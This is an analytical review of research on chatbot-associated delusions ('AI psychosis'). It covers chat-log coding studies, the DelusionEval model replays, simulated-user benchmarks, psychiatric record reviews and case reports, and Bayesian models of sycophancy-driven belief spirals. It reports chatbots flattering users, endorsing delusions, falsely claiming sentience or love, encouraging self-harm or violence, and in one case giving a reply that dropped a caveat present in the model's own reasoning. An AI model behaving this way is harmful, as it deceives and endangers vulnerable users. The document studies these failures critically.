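The logs also contain a great deal of affection. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as average to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The average covers all 19 people's logs, including those of people who mostly discussed inventions, so the ratios partly reflect the difference between romantic conversations and other kinds.

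Conversations also lasted longer after such messages. The researchers counted how many messages followed each one in the same conversation, then compared messages with and without a given code, adjusting for how far into the conversation they came. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and more than 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience.

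The correlation between chatbots' declarations of love and longer conversations has three possible explanations. The declarations may have kept people talking. People who have settled in for a long night might also be more likely to say "I love you". Or the kind of conversation could explain both, since a romantic role-play, unlike a question about a tax form, has no natural end. Separating these explanations would take an experiment in which a chatbot reciprocates affection with some randomly chosen users and politely declines with others, which would be hard to justify running on people who are already unwell.

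Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the timing of messages to study whether users or chatbots drive delusional conversations. They fitted a statistical model to chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A version in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Users tended to set off sharp, immediate rises in delusional content, and the chatbots kept it going over longer stretches, mostly by building on their own earlier messages. These results are consistent with chatbots amplifying delusions over time. They don't show what users would have believed without the chatbot, because "influence" in such a model means only that one side's messages help to predict what comes next.

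### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

People checked every message the language model flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 about suicide or self-harm and 82 about violence. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or referred the user elsewhere in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

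The figures for violence are worse, but the paper reports them inconsistently. One passage gives 17% as the share of violent messages that the chatbot encouraged. A figure caption gives that share as 33.3%, and gives 16.7% as the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence. The research group's later online summary, which cites the published conference version, also uses 33.3% and 16.7%. The 17% looks like the discouragement figure, reported as encouragement by mistake.

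The 33.3% figure is uncertain. Only two participants sent five or more violent messages, so it may mostly describe two people's conversations. And when people checked ten replies that the language model had marked as facilitating violence, a majority agreed with the label on only three. The individual examples are harder to dismiss. One user already wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot adopted his goal, suggesting that he try to resurrect her first and then take revenge with her beside him.

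The paper also gives conflicting figures for romantic interest in the chatbot. In one place it reports that all 19 users expressed it, and in another, as in the online summary, that 15 did. The lower figure appears to count only users with at least five such messages, since the paper's frequency table lists 15 of those users.

### Replaying the conversations with newer models

Most of those replies came from GPT-4o, so they could reflect one unusually agreeable model. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting newer models into the same conversations. It used 677 stretches of up to 20 messages from 18 users' transcripts (589 after removing duplicates), each chosen because it clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours. The tested model receives the real transcript up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply, which another language model scores.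 The test then discards that reply and returns to the original transcript for the next message.

The table gives the share of replies showing three of the behaviours, for some of the models, all available by spring 2026.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
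| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |

The first two rows show why the original transcripts are a misleading baseline. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often on the rerun. The researchers had picked the worst stretches, and almost anything picked for being extreme will look milder on a second attempt. The original conversations may also have included instructions or memories from other chats that the rerun lacked. It is fairer to compare the other models with the rerun of GPT-4o, and on that comparison OpenAI had cut the endorsement of delusions from 36.7% to 1.2%. This suggests that a chatbot need not behave as GPT-4o did.

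Newer models were not always better, though. Across the broader group of delusional behaviours, GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3%, while the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, at about 50%. A model that rarely endorses delusions can still give little help. Qwen3.5-9B endorsed them in 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%.

Even GPT-5.4 did worse in long conversations. Its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers included 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the test. Each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. The people in the logs exchanged hundreds or thousands of messages, so a safety test that stops after one or two could miss the conditions in which they got into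 trouble.

DelusionEval cannot show whether a model would start a delusional spiral. The model being tested continues a transcript in which another model's flattery appears as its own earlier replies, and it may keep up that style even if it would never have adopted it on its own. A model that contradicted the user on the first evening might also have prevented everything that followed, but the test does not measure this.

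### Simulated users

The alternative is to let a conversation develop with an invented user, so that the model's replies affect what comes next. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, a 2025 benchmark built entirely on simulated conversations, many models confirmed the user's delusions. One model instead refused the name and soulmate role the user tried to give it, treated talk of joining it in its world as a sign of suicidal thoughts, and ended by urging the user to call emergency services. All the models did badly with a user who asked about starting a cult under the guise of a commune or retreat, and one gave clear instructions. The models did better when the danger was stated openly.

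In a 2025 blog post, Tim Hua ran multi-turn tests of frontier models with simulated users who had psychotic personas. Nicholls and colleagues (2026), whose work Moore, Mock and colleagues summarise, took one simulated conversation, gave models its earlier messages as history, and coded 200 replies by hand. According to *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), Nicholls and colleagues found that accumulated context revealed differences between models, which agrees with the replay results. The paper criticises their study for testing only five models, using a loosely controlled script, and leaving out delusions about the AI itself. In the paper's own tests, the chatbot is both the user's confidant and an object of the delusion, as it was in about half of the real logs.

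A simulated user is only as realistic as the lines a person or program writes for it. Real logs mix prophecies with soup recipes and cruise plans, but an invented user who grows steadily more psychotic gives a model an easier pattern to spot. Most tests also send messages to a model directly through a developer's interface, while users talk to an app with its own instructions and memory. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two setups over 56 conversations of 20 turns each, which may help show whether that difference explains part of GPT-4o's milder results in the rerun.

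### Which of the techniques are manipulation

The table shows how the earlier definition of manipulation (deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses, intentionally or not) applies to the chatbot behaviours that Moore and colleagues counted. The percentages are averages across participants, and the doubts about accuracy described above apply to them.

| Technique | Share of chatbot messages | Manipulation? |
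|---|---|---|
| Praise and reassurance | 65.0% | Not in itself |
| Restating the user's point | 36.3% | No |
| Ascribing grand significance | 37.5% | Yes, where the claim is baseless |
| Claiming abilities it lacks | 36.7% | Yes |
| Claiming feelings or consciousness | 21.2% | Yes, unless the user takes it as fiction |
| Expressing romantic interest | 9.1% | Depends on whether the user takes it as fiction |
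| Claiming a unique bond | 7.7% | Yes, especially with an isolated user |
| Reporting that others admire the user | 3.6% | Yes, since it cannot know |
| Dismissing counter-evidence | 2.7% | Yes, where the evidence was good |

Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages, and the first two rows account for much of it. That doesn't mean 70% of the messages were manipulative. In DelusionEval, a reply congratulating someone on 30 days of sobriety earned the maximum score for the praise code, though any decent friend would have written the same thing. Praise becomes manipulative when it replaces a reason, as when a user asks whether his proof works and the chatbot tells him he is a genius.

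Fiction is the hardest case because whether a message manipulates can depend on what the reader believes when it arrives. A user who asks for a love letter from an invented character isn't deceived by receiving one. But one participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. The same loving sentences were then deceiving him, although the chatbot may not have changed its style. A model that doesn't track what the user believes will not detect when he stops treating the story as fiction.

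In one example from DelusionEval, a user had told her chatbot that she wanted to travel the world sharing the story of its inception and urging people to honour their AI's autonomy. The test replayed her message to Qwen3.5-397B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its reasoning, it wrote that it should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but could be "alive" within the narrative. Its reply left out this distinction and declared that this was the mission it was born for. The user never saw the reply, which was generated only for scoring, but anyone who received it and believed it would have been deceived.

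This example is more worrying than most for the recruitment model, because a person was volunteering to act in the world on the chatbot's behalf. But she proposed the mission, and Qwen only endorsed it. In the logs, chatbots often endorse users' ideas and sometimes invent details, such as the danger from people suppressing the truth, but the logs don't show a chatbot steering someone towards a goal it had held from the start.

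### The missing comparison

Moore and colleagues collected logs only from cases in which someone had reported harm. The interviews in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) have a similar limitation, because all nine participants identified themselves as having been through a spiral. Without logs from people who came to no harm, nobody can tell whether 37.5% is a high rate of grand claims. GPT-4o may also have made such claims to people with ordinary plans, such as opening a bakery. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe these logs and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

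A useful comparison set would match each participant with several people who used the same model in the same months, for about as many hours and on similar subjects, and who were fine afterwards. Researchers could then apply the same codes to both sets. If the chatbot made grand claims to both groups at about the same rate, the techniques were part of ordinary use, and the harmed users probably differed in something about themselves or their lives. If the rate was much lower in the ordinary conversations, the chatbot's behaviour would look more important, though the harmed users might have drawn it out by making grand claims first. To check that, the researchers could compare only the messages that came before each harmed user's first sign of delusion.

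The most valuable people in the matched set would be those who received the same flattery and were unaffected, since they would show how unusual the susceptible minority is. *AI Psychosis* (2026) makes a start by comparing delusion-related language in a treatment and a control dataset. It also reports that adjusting the AI's replies to a running score of such language in the user's messages considerably dampened the dynamics it measured. But a real matched set needs real private conversations, which the companies hold. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised records with independent researchers, including worrying patterns of use that never led to a report of harm.

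## Clinical records: who became ill, and whether they had been ill before

A chat log starts with the first message, but a patient's medical file may go back years and list earlier admissions, medication, drug use and illness in the family. Psychiatrists have begun to search these files for mentions of chatbots. JAMA Psychiatry published the largest search so far on 7 October 2026.

### The Vanderbilt study

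Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. The centre provided mental health care to 215,712 people between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Zachary Bergson, Julia Sheffield and colleagues at the centre searched its records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI". In a preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they explain that they discarded records unrelated to AI and those whose primary diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three people then read the notes on the remaining 73 patients.

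Twenty-eight patients were classed as having "AI psychosis", meaning that a chatbot seemed to have made their symptoms worse. Another 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes. The last 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes mentioned no chatbot use.

The 28 cases are 0.013% of the patients and average about one every six weeks. At that rate, clinicians at a large centre might notice something new while a psychiatrist elsewhere saw nothing. John Torous, who treats psychosis at a Harvard teaching hospital, expected a wave of patients when he read the news stories, but he said in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that it never came.

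Nobody knows how many of the 215,712 patients used a chatbot, so the 0.013% is not a rate among chatbot users. It also misses every patient whose clinician did not ask about chatbots or did not record the answer. Someone who spent a month on a worthless theory and then gave it up would probably never see a psychiatrist, so the study can't show how many people chatbots mislead without making them ill.

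It also cannot test whether chatbots make psychosis worse, because the raters put a patient in the main group only if they judged that a chatbot had done so. The raters relied on clinicians' notes, and the clinicians had presumably often relied on the patient or family.

### First episodes

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode. The share was 29% among patients who had delusions about AI without recorded chatbot use and 18% among the harmless users, according to *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026), a detailed Russian account of the paper. The patients with AI psychosis were also younger.

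Sheffield thinks people are especially open to a chatbot in the early phase of psychosis, when the world feels strange and they want to know why. She told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers". A chatbot will give them answers at any hour, for as long as they keep asking.

That is plausible, but the difference could have more ordinary causes. Doctors tend to take a longer history from new patients, so a new patient's chatbot use may be more likely to reach the notes. Some of the patients with delusions about AI may have had unrecorded chatbot use and so been placed in the wrong group. The numbers are also small. If the raters had put two of the 17 first-episode patients in the group with delusions about AI instead, the difference between the groups would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard.

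The three groups did not differ significantly in past psychiatric admissions, prescriptions for psychiatric drugs or suicide attempts. Many of the 28 were new to psychosis, but the study found no sign that they had been unusually healthy before it. The groups were small, however, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### The four roles of the chatbot

The raters also assigned the chatbot one of four roles in each of the 28 cases. The roles have the same names as those in a typology that Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux had proposed.

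| Role | What the chatbot did | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifier | Made existing symptoms worse by reinforcing distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object | Became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| Catalyst | Set off new symptoms in someone who had been healthy | 3 |
| Co-author | Built up a harmful story with the patient over many exchanges | 1 |

Torous's example of the object role is a person developing schizophrenia who decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. The schizophrenia would probably still develop without the chatbot. His example of a co-author is the chatbot that encouraged a British teenager who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen.

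The table's count of 18 amplifiers and three catalysts seems to favour the vulnerability reading, but this depends heavily on when the raters took the illness to have begun. Only 11 of the 28 patients had been psychotic before, so at least seven of the 18 amplifier patients were in a first episode. Torous describes the amplifier role as worsening symptoms in people with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which would probably exclude those seven. The Vanderbilt raters presumably counted symptoms from earlier in the same episode. Lehrer's *What is 'AI Psychosis'?* quotes a wording that allows this, since it covers "prodromal" symptoms, the milder changes that often come before a full psychosis.

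Suppose a student becomes suspicious of his flatmates in March, starts discussing them with a chatbot in April and is hospitalized in June. The chatbot would look like an amplifier if his doctor learned that the suspicion came first, and like a catalyst if nobody mentioned it. The rating system has not been clinically validated, so there is no independent evidence that raters can make this distinction reliably from notes.

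### Cases after GPT-4o

Twenty-four of the 28 patients came to the centre's attention after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The study covered about 40 months, 23 of them after the release. At an even rate, about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen in those months, so 24 is a clear increase.

The researchers connect the increase with GPT-4o's sycophancy. But more people were using chatbots by then, and by the spring of 2025 newspapers were reporting such cases, which would have led clinicians to ask about chatbots and record the answers. The increase could therefore have appeared even if GPT-4o did no harm. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search word "ChatGPT", so some of the other patients may have been using a different company's product.

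### The Danish record review

A group led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard at Aarhus University had already done a similar search in Denmark. According to the university's *New research*, the group screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT" and found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences.

Only 11 of the 38 cases concerned delusions. Others involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five), which the Vanderbilt search would have excluded unless the patient was also psychotic. The 11 patients with delusions are about 0.02% of everyone in the Danish records, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. The rates are close, given that the Danish group used fewer search terms, covered a shorter period and required only that the notes be compatible with harm.

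The Danish notes also described 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness. Comparing them with the 38 cases of possible harm wouldn't show whether chatbots harm more patients than they help, because a psychiatrist has more reason to record that a chatbot agreed with a patient's delusion than that it explained his medication well.

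Mentions of harmful chatbot use became more frequent over time. Østergaard attributes part of the rise to staff awareness, but thinks the records show only "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, since nobody systematically asked the patients about chatbot use, but the review cannot settle the question. His group says the review does not document a causal link.

### Four patients in detail

The Danish researchers could not describe their patients individually because readers might have identified them. Case reports do, sometimes with the chat log.

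Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) treated Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. After a long stretch on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. She kept using it through another sleepless night and urged it to use "magical realism energy". It then told her that tools for digital resurrection were emerging, and later reassured her, "You're not crazy." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could talk to her brother.

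She recovered on an antipsychotic and went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted her stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while traveling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. Pierre and colleagues note that the chatbot had done little to encourage the second episode, which suggests that the illness could return without its help. But they are firm, based on the logs of the first episode, that the chatbot helped the delusion form.

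*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties whose behaviour changed after he took several drugs at a recreational event. He asked GPT-4o whether he had created a parallel universe and what mania was. It told him he was expanding rather than broken, and that other people could mistake his awakening for a mental health crisis. It also gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, and said the chatbot's advice had influenced his decision.

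That refusal may not show persuasion, even though the patient followed a chatbot's recommendation over a doctor's. He refused olanzapine again later, in a private clinic, when his care plan kept him away from ChatGPT, so he may simply not have wanted to take it. Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, who wrote the report, consider the drugs the more likely cause of his illness.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. When they took away her phone, they found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. It had told her that a boy returned her feelings, which it couldn't have known, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her mania cleared up within three weeks of treatment. About two months after she first came to hospital,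 she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

All three patients had other possible causes for their illness.

| Patient | Sleep | Drugs and medicines | Psychiatric background | Other strains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 | A 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Methylphenidate (a stimulant) and venlafaxine (an antidepressant) | Depression, anxiety, attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, "magical thinking" | Her brother's death three years earlier |
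| Man, 30s | About 5 hours over six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | None known | Work stress, gambling debt, a parent's death |
| Girl, 13 | A week of total insomnia | Highly caffeinated energy drinks | Anxiety, low mood, suicidal thoughts; mood disorder in the family | Probable virus, past bullying, loneliness, school pressure, romantic rejection |

All three cases involved severe sleep loss, which can itself bring on mania. The girl later said she used to stay up for five hours at night talking to the chatbot. If the lost sleep made her ill, the chatbot contributed, but not by persuading her of anything. An online game that kept her awake might have done the same. The cause therefore matters a great deal to anyone using her case as evidence about AI persuasion.

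Chatbots can contribute to psychosis by at least one other route. Pierre and colleagues mention an earlier report of a patient who became psychotic after taking sodium bromide, which can poison the nervous system, at a chatbot's suggestion. In that case the chatbot's words led the patient to take the bromide, and the bromide caused the psychosis.

The strongest evidence for induction comes from a report by Østergaard and Klaus Munkholm that has not yet been peer reviewed. A man in his twenties began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and moved on to deeply personal subjects. Over eight weeks he became manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way of predicting the stock market that would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently confirmed these beliefs, and he contacted several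 politicians about them. His doctors found no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no physical disorder. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

His case provides much less evidence for the vulnerability reading, but it does not refute it. Bipolar disorder often first appears in the twenties, and some of the people who develop it will be healthy students with no known family history who happen to be using ChatGPT. Seven good months are encouraging, but a second manic episode could still come years later. If he stays well for ten years, the evidence that the chatbot caused the first episode will be much stronger.

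He also comes closest of the four patients to the recruitment model, since he approached politicians on behalf of a movement he thought he had joined. The woman and the man in his thirties would have been poor recruits, because they were in hospital within days of falling ill.

### Why "no history" does not mean "not vulnerable"

Nobody has a history of psychosis before a first episode, so a family can truthfully report "no previous history" whether the person was otherwise healthy or would soon have developed schizophrenia anyway.

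The early signs are also easy to miss. Dominic Oliver of the University of Oxford and his co-authors note in a study of health records that most people with a first episode never came to the attention of the specialist services that look for people at high risk. NIH's *Development and validation of an electronic health record prediction tool* (2020), a summary of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, states that treatment in the United States often starts one to three years late. Someone who reached hospital in the summer of 2025 could have been ill since 2023, so three months of heavy chatbot use before the admission might have come long after the illness began.

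Pierre and colleagues list what a careful history might find in patients whom the press described as healthy, including undiagnosed mood disorders, a family history of psychosis, recent trauma, cannabis or caffeine use, belief in the paranormal, and a tendency to be impressed by statements that sound profound but mean nothing. The list is a useful warning, but it is too broad to explain why only a few people became ill, since almost anyone would have something on it. Calling patients "vulnerable" is informative only if researchers define the term before they know who fell ill, and then check whether the people who met the definition fell ill more often.

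Even if every patient was already vulnerable, chatbots could still have caused some of the illnesses. Kwame McKenzie, chief scientist at the Center for Addiction and Mental Health, points out in Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă* that many people with pre-psychotic thinking never develop psychosis. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 such people would become psychotic without a chatbot, and that months of using a flattering one raised the number to 250. All 250 would have been vulnerable, but the chatbot would have caused 50 of the illnesses. A psychiatrist examining one of the 250 could not tell whether that patient was among the 50.

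### Delusions without other symptoms

Morrin found delusions but no hallucinations or disordered thought in the cases described in 17 press reports. His later review in The Lancet Psychiatry covered 20 and found the same. He suggests that "AI-associated delusions" may be a more neutral name than "AI psychosis".

If the pattern is real, it could mean that conversation played a large part in causing the delusions, since talking can change what people believe but it is hard to see how it could make them hear voices. It might also mean that some of these people have delusional disorder, in which a person holds one or more delusions for at least a month without the other prominent symptoms of psychosis. Or they might be manic, since mania often brings grand ideas about oneself and need not involve hallucinations. All four patients described above were manic or possibly manic (the hospital could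 not rule out bipolar disorder in Ms. A).

The pattern looks weaker in the patients doctors examined. The 13-year-old heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and believed other people had access to her thoughts. Ms. A was disorganised when she arrived at hospital, and her thoughts raced from one subject to the next. The man in his thirties had no hallucinations, but his speech was disorganised too. Morrin's finding may therefore arise partly because reporters miss some symptoms. Patients with obvious hallucinations may also be diagnosed with schizophrenia, after which nobody sees the case as being about a chatbot.

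### How many coincidences to expect

The grant summary from the NIH puts the number of adolescents and young adults in the United States who have a first episode of psychosis at about 100,000 a year. In a population of about 330 million, that is roughly 30 per 100,000 people, three times the figure used for illustration earlier. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, going by the company's estimate that 560,000 people, or 0.07% of them, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the American rate held for all of those users and the chatbot had no effect at all, the expected number of first episodes among them would be

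$$800{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{30}{100{,}000} = 240{,}000 \text{ a year.}$$

The true number could be well above or below this. The American figure leaves out people who first fall ill in middle age, and rates differ between countries. ChatGPT's users may also be younger than the general population, which would raise the number.

Most of the 240,000 would have used ChatGPT only occasionally, so their illnesses would not become stories about AI. But if one in 100 had been talking to it for hours every day, that would be 2,400 people a year, or about 46 a week, whose families had watched them become absorbed in a chatbot and then lose touch with reality. The Human Line Project, a support group for people in such crises, had about 400 members after more than a year. Coincidence alone could therefore produce more cases than the public has heard of.

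The number of known cases is therefore not evidence for or against coincidence. A real effect would have to appear as more cases than coincidence would produce, or as a pattern in time that coincidence can't explain.

### What a real effect would look like

A real effect could easily be too small to detect in the national total of first episodes. Denmark has about six million people, so a rate of 30 per 100,000 would mean about 1,800 first episodes a year, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 40 in either direction. If 1% of Danes used chatbots very heavily and this doubled their risk, there would be 18 more cases a year, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

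Comparing patients with healthy people would work better than tracking totals. Researchers could match each of several hundred patients in a first episode with healthy people of the same age, sex and neighbourhood, and compare how much they had all used chatbots. They would have to measure use in the months before the first symptom rather than the months before admission, because people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more, just as the manic patient in Karthik Sarma's example takes more showers. If heavy use before any symptom was twice as common among the patients, and the risk rose with hours of use, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Heavy users might still be lonelier or sleep worse to begin with, so the researchers would need to measure loneliness and sleep too.

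Changes to ChatGPT allow a sharper test, because an illness that was coming anyway should not depend on which version of the model was running that month. If flattery makes people psychotic, first episodes among ChatGPT users should have risen in the weeks after OpenAI made the model more agreeable and fallen after it made the model less so, with no such change among users of other chatbots at those times. OpenAI has the exact dates of its model changes, and hospitals record when patients arrive. Privacy law would make it difficult to join the two sets of records, and the delay between first symptoms and treatment would make the timing less precise.

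Such a study would also have to count every first episode among users, not only those in which a clinician had noted a chatbot. A flattering model could turn many delusions about the television into delusions about ChatGPT without making more people ill. The number of patients with "AI psychosis" would then rise after the release, as it did at Vanderbilt.

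## Strengthening a belief or planting a new one: models and experiments on sycophancy

For anyone worried about manipulation, a chatbot's effect on people's beliefs matters more than whether it makes them ill. A sycophantic chatbot strengthens the beliefs its users already hold. It may agree with a man who thinks he has solved fusion energy, and an hour later with his neighbour, who thinks fusion research is a fraud. That could be a strong influence, but it doesn't push users toward any particular belief. A manipulator needs to do that, because most of the people he wants to persuade won't already lean toward his view.

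The terms amplification and induction combine three things that can vary separately: how much the user's confidence changed, whether the belief was present at the start, and who chose its direction. The chatbot's claim about Stein-Erik Soelberg's restaurant receipt was new, but he set the direction, because he already suspected his mother. In the case of Dennis Biesma's Eva, by his account, the chatbot supplied both the claim and the direction. Direction matters most for recruitment, since a recruiter can accept modest confidence if the user believes what the recruiter wants.

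### What five agreements are worth

Suppose a man has a theory of gravity and gives it a 1% chance of being right. He describes it to a chatbot, which calls it promising. He reckons that he would be four times as likely to hear this if the theory were true as if it were false. He comes back four more times, hears the same, and treats each reply as independent evidence. His odds start at 1 to 99, and each agreement multiplies them by four:

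$$\frac{1}{99} \times 4^5 = \frac{1024}{99} \approx 10.3$$

Odds of about ten to one make him 91% sure.

His arithmetic is correct, but his multiplier of four is wrong. The multiplier is the chance of hearing agreement if the theory is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if the theory is false. If the chatbot always agrees, both chances are 100% and the multiplier is one, so he should still be at 1% however many times it agrees. If it agrees with every true theory and nine out of ten false ones, five agreements should take him to about 1.7%. He also wrongly treats the five agreements as independent. Asking the same chatbot again is more like calling the same friend five times than consulting five experts, and a single agreement, even with a multiplier of four, would have taken him only to about 4%.

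He isn't being stupid, because four would be a cautious guess for a physicist, who hears many bad theories and rejects nearly all of them. The theory was his at the start and he chose its direction, so this is pure amplification. Yet he began by thinking the theory was almost certainly false and ends up ready to write to the newspapers.

### An ideal reasoner talking to a flatterer

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such a user. An ideal Bayesian always updates beliefs correctly by the odds rule above. Their example is a woman who does not know whether vaccines are safe. In each round of the conversation, she voices an opinion at random, weighted by her current beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so. The chatbot then looks at two pieces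 of evidence, like the day's headlines. Vaccines are safe in this example, and each headline has a 60% chance of pointing to safety and a 40% chance of pointing to danger. (If vaccines were dangerous, the percentages would be reversed.) The chatbot tells her about one headline.

When the chatbot is impartial, it picks a headline at random and reports it truthfully. When it is sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary. It is sycophantic in a share π of the rounds, but the user assumes it is always impartial.

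Each report of danger therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5. She starts at 50%, so once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99% sure of something false, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. With an impartial chatbot, such spirals almost never happened. They became more common as π rose, and when the chatbot was sycophantic in every round, half the users spiralled. The other half became just as certain of the truth, although neither group had received any real evidence. The opinions users happened to voice early on determined which belief they ended up with.

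A chatbot that made up headlines at random, without regard to the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals than a sycophantic one at every level above zero. Sycophancy adds a feedback loop, in which the user's opinion shapes the evidence she sees and that evidence shapes her next opinion.

It is hard to say how sycophantic real chatbots are. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50–70% as a rough figure for π, taken from SycEval, a test that challenged chatbots' answers to questions in mathematics and medicine. But SycEval also counts cases in which the chatbot was right to give way, as Iyer (2025) explains in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The chatbots went from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases. In the simulation, even π = 0.1 produced significantly more spirals than an impartial chatbot did, though with 10,000 conversations per setting, a very small difference would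 be statistically significant.

### Sticking to the truth, and warning the user

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the chatbot could choose which headline to report but could not invent any. Spirals became rarer, but they were still more frequent when π was higher.

In the model, vaccines are safe, so an impartial chatbot reports danger 40% of the time. A sycophantic chatbot that has to tell the truth can report danger whenever at least one of its two headlines points that way, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). The woman therefore hears of danger in 64% of the rounds when she voices doubt. An impartial chatbot would report danger 60% of the time if vaccines really were dangerous, so true reports give her almost exactly the evidence she would expect if her fears were justified.

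The other remedy was to warn the user about sycophancy. A warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but she has to estimate how often it does so (π) during the conversation. The warning made spirals much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 0.5 they declined, because heavy flattery is easy to notice. Oddly, a warned user was more likely to spiral with a sycophantic chatbot that could only say true things than with one that could make things up, probably because selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

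The warned user's risk is limited, however. Her model of the chatbot is correct except that she doesn't know π. If she starts at even odds, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. If it happened more often, her 99% confidence would be wrong more than 1% of the time, and she would not be an ideal reasoner. The result that half the users spiral applies only to users who mistake a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial source. The paper's title is true of both kinds of user, but the effect is small for the warned ones. Chandra and colleagues argue that small effects matter with so many users, and quote Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

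Warnings about sycophancy help real users less than they help ideal ones. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling. The paper also cites studies in which some people who noticed the flattery became sceptical while others were content with it, including one who said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

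### Why the starting point matters so much

The simulated woman starts out 50% confident in the false view, which makes her a poor match for the man with his theory of gravity. Chandra and colleagues say that users who lean towards the truth at the start spiral less often, but that the comparisons between chatbots come out the same. For outlandish beliefs, though, the rate of spiralling is what matters. If she started at 1%, she would voice the false view in about one message out of 100. The chatbot would agree with the truth in its replies to the other 99, and she would almost certainly end up believing the truth. Taken literally, this model does not explain how anyone comes to believe that he has broken mathematics.

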